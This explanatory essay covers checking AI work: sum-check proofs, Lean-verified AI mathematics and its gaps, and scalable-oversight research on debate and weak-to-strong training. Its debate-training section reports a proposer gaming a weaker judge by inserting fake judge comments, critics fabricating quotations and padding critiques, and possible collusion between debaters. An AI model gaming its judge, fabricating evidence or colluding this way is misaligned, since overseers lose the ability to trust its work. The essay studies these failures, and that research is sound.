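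This is an interactive proof. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) restates the usual definition, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier who has limited computing power and makes random choices. A theorem called IP = PSPACE shows that such a verifier can check the answer to any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if working out the answer would take longer than the age of the universe. This includes "no" answers, such as the claim that the enormous sudoku has no solution. Theorists have analysed debate in similar terms.

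The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real prover has. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a more practical protocol for someone who pays another party to run a large computation and wants to check the result without repeating it. As *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains, the protocol divides the computation into layers, each of which uses the results of the one before. If the final answer is wrong, something in the previous layer must also be wrong, and so on back to the original data, which the verifier has. The verifier's work grows in proportion to the number of layers and the amount of data, but only with the logarithm of the total number of operations. The protocol therefore saves a lot of work when each layer contains many operations, but little when the computation is a long chain in which each step has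 to wait for the one before.

### One round with small numbers

Within each layer, the verifier uses a method called sum-check. Suppose a company says it has added up the values of 2xy + 3x + y + 1 for every case in which x and y are 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the total is 14, but the company says 15.

The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives the sum over both values of y. The correct formula is 8x + 3. But its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 3 and 11, which add up to 14, and the verifier will compare that with the company's total. So the company has to send a false formula such as 9x + 3, whose values are 3 and 12.

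The verifier picks a random value for x between 0 and 100, say 5. (The arithmetic wraps around after 100, as a clock does after 12.) The company's formula gives 48 and the correct one gives 43, so the company is committed to a false claim about x = 5. In the next round the verifier does the same with y. No sums remain after that, so she computes one value of the original expression herself and sees that it doesn't match the company's claim.

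An honest prover always passes. The company gets away with the lie in the first round only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which the two formulas agree. Here that number is 0, so the chance is 1 in 101. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound. If the expression has n variables and degree d, and the verifier picks from F possible values, the chance of being fooled is at most n × d / F. The example has two variables and degree 2, so the bound is 4/101, or about 4%. If F is a 19-digit number instead, the bound falls below one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

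Adding four values directly would be easier than using sum-check, but 50 variables give more than a quadrillion values, and the verifier still needs only 50 rounds. Sum-check works because a prover who lies about one total has to send a formula that is wrong almost everywhere, so the verifier will probably catch the lie with a single random question.

### Lean and the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have to read the arguments behind most of their colleagues' results, which can take years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He then had to fix some problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

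Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do this checking. People or AI systems write a theorem in Lean and prove it in steps basic enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing such a proof, because the checker will reject the result and make the model try again. Helfgott's proof passed a formal check in November 2026.

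On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had got only as far as three dimensions, in 2025. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, which established that the proof was right, and published both versions on 26 October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes how OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. People will need longer to understand the proof than the day it took to check it.

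Earlier that month OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate, but she could not read the paper without AI help and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics.

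Lean proofs can be far too long to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading that proof at five seconds a line would take about twelve years of full-time work.

People still do some of the checking. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns that need cables. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists already had an equally fast method that relied on random choices, but for decades nobody could find one that didn't. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three write that AI generated the main ideas, with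 "minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. A competence rule would have stopped them from giving this problem to an AI, because nobody had been able to solve it. But they needed years of training to check the answer, and a reader without that training has to trust them.

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff also take responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments came from the model, much as a solicitor answers for a clerk's work.

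A mathematician who uses Lean doesn't need to choose a reliable prover, because Lean's kernel will reject a false proof. She doesn't need to step in either, because if the kernel rejects a proof, she has lost only some time and can ask for another, whereas a surgeon can't undo a bad anaesthetic.

### Proving the wrong thing

Someone who asks for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might get 1 and 8,051. That answer passes the check but is useless, because the request should have excluded 1. Formal statements of theorems can have the same flaw. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone entered it into Lean without requiring the numbers to be positive, an AI could disprove that version with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof.

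noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that such a mistake causes no visible failure. The result is a true theorem about something else, so a person has to read the statement and decide whether it means what it should. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is much less work than reading the proof. The statement fits on one line, while Claude's Lean proof, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), has 13 million.

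OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, and 42% of them came with complete Lean proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about one of the most important results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The paper for that result is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. To judge those nine lines, a mathematician has to know what the zeta function is, but not how to prove anything new about it.

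The formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. In December OpenAI released six papers on spaces called exotic four-spheres. Lean accepted a proof that one exists, which is enough to disprove a famous conjecture, but the papers conclude that there are infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

In software, the statement to be proved is a specification of what the program should do, which can contain bugs. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in encryption code that the company Cryspen had presented as verified, two of them in the mathematical specification. The two companies were in a public dispute at the time. A proof also depends on everything the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified compression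 program with many odd inputs and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

Lean also accepts any axiom that a proof's author declares, so a reader should check for those. An audit published by the Ethereum Foundation found that one verification project had assumed, among other things, that certain lookup tables were correct.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proofs about software, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

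The property they proved is narrow. Developers test these libraries with programs that feed them large amounts of random input to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. Each will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, and most laptops and phones use other processors.

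This is still valuable, because attackers often break in through memory errors and random testing can try only some of the possible inputs. But a library for unzipping files could have the property and still return an empty file every time. Knowing whether it unzips files correctly requires a proof of a different statement.

### Work with no statement to prove

Many professional tasks have no formal statement. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, getting real-world data accurate enough to prove much would be very hard.

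Reading a retinal photograph is one such task. No formula defines a diseased retina, so the best available standard is the judgment of specialists, who sometimes disagree. If the software reports disease, it can at least mark the lesion for someone to check. Missing disease is the more dangerous mistake, but when the software reports a healthy eye, it has no lesion to mark.

There is also no formal statement of whether a client should accept a settlement, because the answer depends on how a judge will react and how much the client minds waiting. The trustee deciding whether to pay for a motorbike has the same difficulty. Other tasks can be partly formalised. A program could prove that a will gives away exactly 100% of an estate, but not that the client meant to leave the house to her nephew.

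### Cross-examining a language model

Some claims have a definite answer but have not been written in Lean, and a person might be able to check them by questioning a language model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) works out when this is reliable. The claim stays fixed during the questioning, and the person rejects it if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

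A passed check is evidence only if the person knows that a false claim would fail it with at least some fixed probability, whatever the model answers. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't meet this standard, though it can help the person decide what to check next. The person must also perform each check correctly with some known minimum probability. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c, then the check in practice passes a false claim with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The product of these bounds over all the checks is an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim.

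A true claim must also be able to survive the checks, and with each extra check the model may give an inadequate answer or the person may make a mistake. If the model and the person each get a check right 99% of the time, a true claim has at least a 90% chance of surviving five checks, but only at least a 67% chance of surviving twenty. The person also has limited time and gets tired.

These conditions are hard to meet even for simple work. In the paper's main example, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and repeatedly picks one at random to check. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, each check has a 1% chance of finding the clash. Even an organiser who never makes mistakes would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of missing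 it below 5%, whereas going through the list once would take her 100 checks and be certain to find it.

Random checks work much better on a matrix product, the result of multiplying two grids of numbers. A quick randomised test catches a wrong product at least half of the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with redoing the whole multiplication by hand, for the same total effort. Under their assumptions, a person redoing the multiplication could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, above their 5% target. The five tests lower this to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assume how much effort each method takes instead of measuring it, and if redoing the multiplication took half the effort they assumed, it would meet their targets too.

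Like sum-check, the tests work because one wrong number affects the answers to many possible questions. Most professional mistakes are more like the clash in the schedule. A wrong date in clause nine of a contract leaves the other clauses looking fine, so a lawyer who asks about those won't find it.

The paper also reports simulations in which one language model defended answers to difficult exam questions and another challenged them. The answers the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how often a human challenger would make mistakes.

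## A weaker judge choosing between stronger AI debaters

If a second AI system told the conference organiser that Lee's two sessions overlap, she could confirm the clash with a single check of the schedule. Debate uses this idea by having AI systems argue opposing sides, or having one criticise another's answer, before a weaker judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system made the most useful true statements, and the winner gets the reward. Neither system has to take a particular side, and both may give the same answer. After training, developers can use a system's first answer without running a debate.

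### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where a traveller should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought about passports, but she can judge that last point. She hears nothing about Bali's beaches because each system makes only its strongest reply. If the first system had a better objection to Bali than the passport, it should have used it.

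Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows more exactly how a debate narrows. Suppose one system, the proposer, claims there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. The judge can test one number but doesn't want to test a hundred. She asks the proposer to split its total, and it says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. A second system, the critic, says the 11 is wrong. The proposer then has to split the 11, and says 6 up to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. The critic objects to the 5. Four more splits leave the proposer claiming that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and gets 13, so the claim is false and the critic wins.

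The judge has only added some small numbers and done one division. If the range went up to a billion, the systems would need about 30 splits, and she would still test only one number. A proposer that gave the right total could split it truthfully every time, and the critic would have nothing false to point to.

Random questions work in sum-check, but they would usually miss this lie because it affects only one number in a hundred. The judge therefore relies on the critic to find it. This is why Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle.

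"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with a small image classifier as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge chose the honest system's digit 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and it had to commit to a false digit in advance. A liar has more freedom in an argument about a contract or a diagnosis.

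### What debate could reach in theory

A judge who can check a finished answer can handle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues show that she can handle more questions if a critic may object to the answer, and more again if the proposer may reply to the objection. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class as interactive proofs with one prover.

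It therefore isn't obvious why anyone needs a second system. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorems about single provers require a task with a precise mathematical definition. The theorems fail if some steps depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Two competing systems can still convince a judge in such cases. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that would do this with one.)

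The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge is always right about the final step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the honest side doesn't need unlimited computing power. In their "doubly-efficient" debate, the honest system does only slightly more work than solving the problem takes, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One system writes out its reasoning, the other points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge looks at that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is, so a person would read no more sentences to rate a 300-page contract than to rate a three-page one.

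This works only if people could have checked all of the reasoning, given enough time. The theorems allow for judges whose answers vary at random, but they use human judgement as the standard of correctness, so if everyone would make the same mistake about a clause, that mistake counts as the right answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI's full reasoning can be far too long to write out in a form that people could check, even when a version that another AI could follow is short. The debaters then have to break the claim into smaller claims as they go, as in the example with the primes. But in that example the critic always knew which half of the range contained the error.

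Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen claim in the same way.

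The honest debater can only say there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart. She could check some steps herself, but if one step in a thousand is wrong, checking fifty at random gives her a 5% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example, because she could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They had more trouble with physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In their recipe for a bad argument, a debater starts with the answer he has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He asserts the claim, says that it supports his answer, and repeats the process. The argument soon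 rests on many plausible claims, some of them false, and even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

They conclude that debate can be trusted only when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, or when it would take many flaws to make the argument fail. This leaves out a lot of what experts know. An experienced nurse may be right that a patient is about to get worse without being able to argue for it in steps a layperson could check.

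Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with a paper on prover-estimator debate, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents on its website. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a part whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the two argue about that part in the same way. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't tell which probabilities to challenge, so hiding the flaw gains it nothing.

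The guarantee depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning are often unstable. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all hold, and each is 99.99% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. Few judges could tell whether a single step is 99.99% or 99.9% likely.

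### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of this theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. In training, they have to learn this from her verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the proposer gives an answer, both debaters argue, and the judge rules. The debaters see the verdicts but never the correct answers.

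They found that for some problems, two systems that try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while two that cooperate can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating systems can choose the arguments on which the judge's verdict will teach them the most about the judge's standard, even if one system loses.

The other main result is that a judge's mistakes can do much more harm in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from examples. Each wrong label causes roughly one extra mistake in the long run. In debate, some problems take only d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10 and the judge gets one verdict in a hundred wrong, the system could get about one question in ten wrong. These are worst cases, which real training may not resemble, but they suggest that a judge who is right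 99% of the time may not be good enough.

### People as judges

Human judges make many more mistakes than that, partly because they start with opinions of their own. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

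About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably give the wrong answer to a question about American policy on them in the 1970s.

The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across five versions of the experiment. In the basic debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, possibly a false one, and the judge can ask it questions. Under consultancy, accuracy was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

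The gain from debate looks smaller when compared with random guessing. Of the 92 people behind these percentages, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If they had all dropped their beliefs and guessed, 46 would have been right on average, and 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The consultancy group also had less to gain from guessing, because it started at about 50%.

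The evidence is stronger for groups. Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers into votes weighted by confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (47 of 72 groups), a result that guessing would rarely produce. Simple votes did nearly as well, at 62.5%. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with each other. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

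People were also right more often when they were confident. After a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also told some models to hold a mistaken or a correct belief, to imitate the human participants. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's.

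Using more AI judges didn't reliably help, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. When the panel contained different models with different personas, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

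GPT-5.2 was right far more often before reading a debate than people were after one, although the paper's title might suggest that people are better judges than AI. The model had probably seen the relevant facts in training, and a debate can't add much for a judge who already knows the answer. People could also have looked up the answers to these questions, whereas oversight is hardest when nobody has the answer. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and no outside expert verified them.

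### When a critic helps an AI judge

In early experiments, the debaters often had information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything. Some of the early benefit may have come from debaters quoting useful parts of the text, which helps less when an overseer has all the documents but can't understand them.

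In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A proposer gave a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. Their scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything.

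Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
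| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic, mostly summarising what each side had said. Some staff in the Danish diabetes study similarly left image quality to the software.

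Most of the benefit came from fewer false acceptances, meaning wrong solutions that the judge passed. These fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings, while false rejections hardly changed. The drop is useful for training because a false acceptance rewards a system for bad work.

A single critique did as well as a full exchange, and the two led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, judges did worse when a second consultant replaced the critic, so they seem to have needed criticism more than extra argument.

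Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also had the most capable models. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that debate helps if the judge is above a certain level of capability. A judge may therefore need to be fairly good at the task before debate improves its performance.

### Training with debate

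In those experiments, the debaters stayed the same. In training, they change in whatever way wins more verdicts, which may include learning to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

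Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to game the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its real accuracy fell. It started inserting fake comments from the judge into its solutions, and was doing so in about 90% of them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap, though that is only two percentage points. The stability matters more, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

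Kenton and colleagues also tried two methods without a critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster gaming, and making the proposer number its steps lowered accuracy.

But the critic also learned to game the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, and the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. They think debate training produces this kind of gaming by default, unless developers restrict the debaters. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic made up quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply helped this weaker judge but made no difference to the normal one. A reply may therefore help more in training than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest, at least when the judge is easy to fool.

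Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. In the Wells experiment, the proposer also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The problems were easier, and the models could solve most of them before training.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the Google DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers keep only the proposer after training, so the critic's dishonesty doesn't matter much. The critic's 150-word limit is a bigger worry, because it may be too short to explain a subtle mistake.

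Convincing a judge of the truth is also harder than one might hope. In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

Debate also works only if both systems are trying to win. Two copies of the same model might instead cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to avoid this by starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, so the models must already be somewhat trustworthy before debate begins.

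The researchers expect each generation of AI, rather than people, to judge the next generation's debates, because AI can now produce millions of words on a single task. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results. Auditors need a way to know whether the verdicts were right, which was easy here only because the researchers had an answer key.

### As the gap in ability grows

Elasky and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. For the same rating gap between overseer and overseen system, overseers succeeded most often in debate.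 But in all four games, they succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

One response is to have each model oversee one that is only slightly more capable, but the chance of failure grows with each link in the chain. If each link works 90% of the time, a chain of five works 59% of the time.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. A judge who is about as capable learns little from them, and one who is much weaker can't evaluate their arguments. However, the researchers didn't vary the capability gap directly, and their human judges, who were probably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges were, don't fit the pattern neatly.

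### What the judge has to be able to do

The judge in a debate must be able to tell which side is right about one disputed step, once the debaters have made it as simple as they can. She doesn't need to be able to do the task or check all of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has to settle a dispute in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. If both sides accept three premises and disagree only about whether a conclusion follows from them, she may be able to decide without knowing what most of the words mean.

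The judge also has to do the check, instead of siding with the debater who sounds more certain or agrees with what she already thought. Competence rules don't test for this, and people who are good at a job may be bad at checking, as some of the more knowledgeable staff in the KPMG study were.

Debate usually demands less knowledge from the judge than the competence rule does, because someone who can do a job can normally check one step of it, but it demands more resistance to persuasion, because the debaters argue better than she does. Unlike the competence rule, it also depends on the critic. If the critic can't find the flaw in a wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it, however careful she is.

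The family doctor could meet this standard for some photographs but not others. Suppose a critic tells her the software has missed a lesion, and she sees a faint dark dot that could be a lesion or dust on the lens. The proposer says it is dust. She can settle this by looking at other patients' photographs from the same camera, because dust would show up in the same place in all of them. But if the proposer says the dot is a harmless variation in the retina, telling the difference may depend on having seen thousands of retinas. The debaters may then have no simpler step to show her, and she would have to decide which system to believe.

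## Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from a less capable one's labels. This requires less of the overseer than debate, where the judge has to get each verdict right, because the student can sometimes learn the right answers from a teacher that is often wrong. Whether it can do so depends on what it already knows. Similarly, a pianist who hears a song hummed badly can play it without the wrong notes if she knows the song, but if she has never heard it, she can only play what was hummed.

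### The experiment of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. They worked at OpenAI and had no such systems to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the people. Their method had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the teacher, and some of its labels are wrong.
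2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, or roughly the best that the large model can do.

The teacher gets some correct labels in step 1 because it stands in for a person who knows something about the task, but not enough.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

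PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would get a PGR of 0, as the research group EleutherAI points out. A student that did worse than its teacher would get a negative PGR.

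In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get one answer in ten wrong. PGR is also unreliable when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as telling whether a review is positive, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% of it when teacher and student were close in size.

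The reward models that developers use to train chatbots had the worst results, with a PGR that was usually about 0.1. This matters more than the chess result because the labels for reward models come from people.

Some simple changes helped, but none worked in every setting. On the language tasks, the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it made smaller students slightly worse. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but not with reward models.

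### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose a teacher labels film reviews and gets 60% of them right. If its mistakes are random, about 60 of every 100 similar positive reviews will have the right label. A student that gives similar reviews the same answer will learn the majority label and get nearly all 100 right.

Suppose the teacher gets ordinary reviews right but takes sarcastic ones literally. Every sarcastic review then has the wrong label, so the student has no correct majority to learn from among them. A student that can recognise sarcasm may learn that sarcastic praise counts as praise.

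*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the general point that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. So the more accurate of two teachers isn't always better to learn from. A teacher that is right 80% of the time but always misreads sarcasm could do more harm than one that is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes at random.

The students in the 2023 experiments copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so some of the answers they shared must have been wrong. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it kept training on the teacher's labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. Burns and colleagues also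 found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though larger models have more capacity to store them.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations that theorists have offered for why students surpass their teachers: the student has more capacity, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. The paper then shows that, in a simple linear model, a student with none of these advantages can still outperform its teacher when it is trained on too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

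How much the student improves on its teacher depends on the conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a simple kind of neural network. In the best case, the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. In other cases, the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out a teacher's noise, but what it learns is limited by whatever the teacher cannot represent. The student may even discard something useful to match the labels. These results come from models far simpler than a chatbot, but they agree with the experiments that the kind of mistakes the teacher makes matters as well as the number.

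### What the student has to know already

A stronger model can't correct the errors in a weaker model's labels if it lacks relevant knowledge of its own. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text before training for a particular task.

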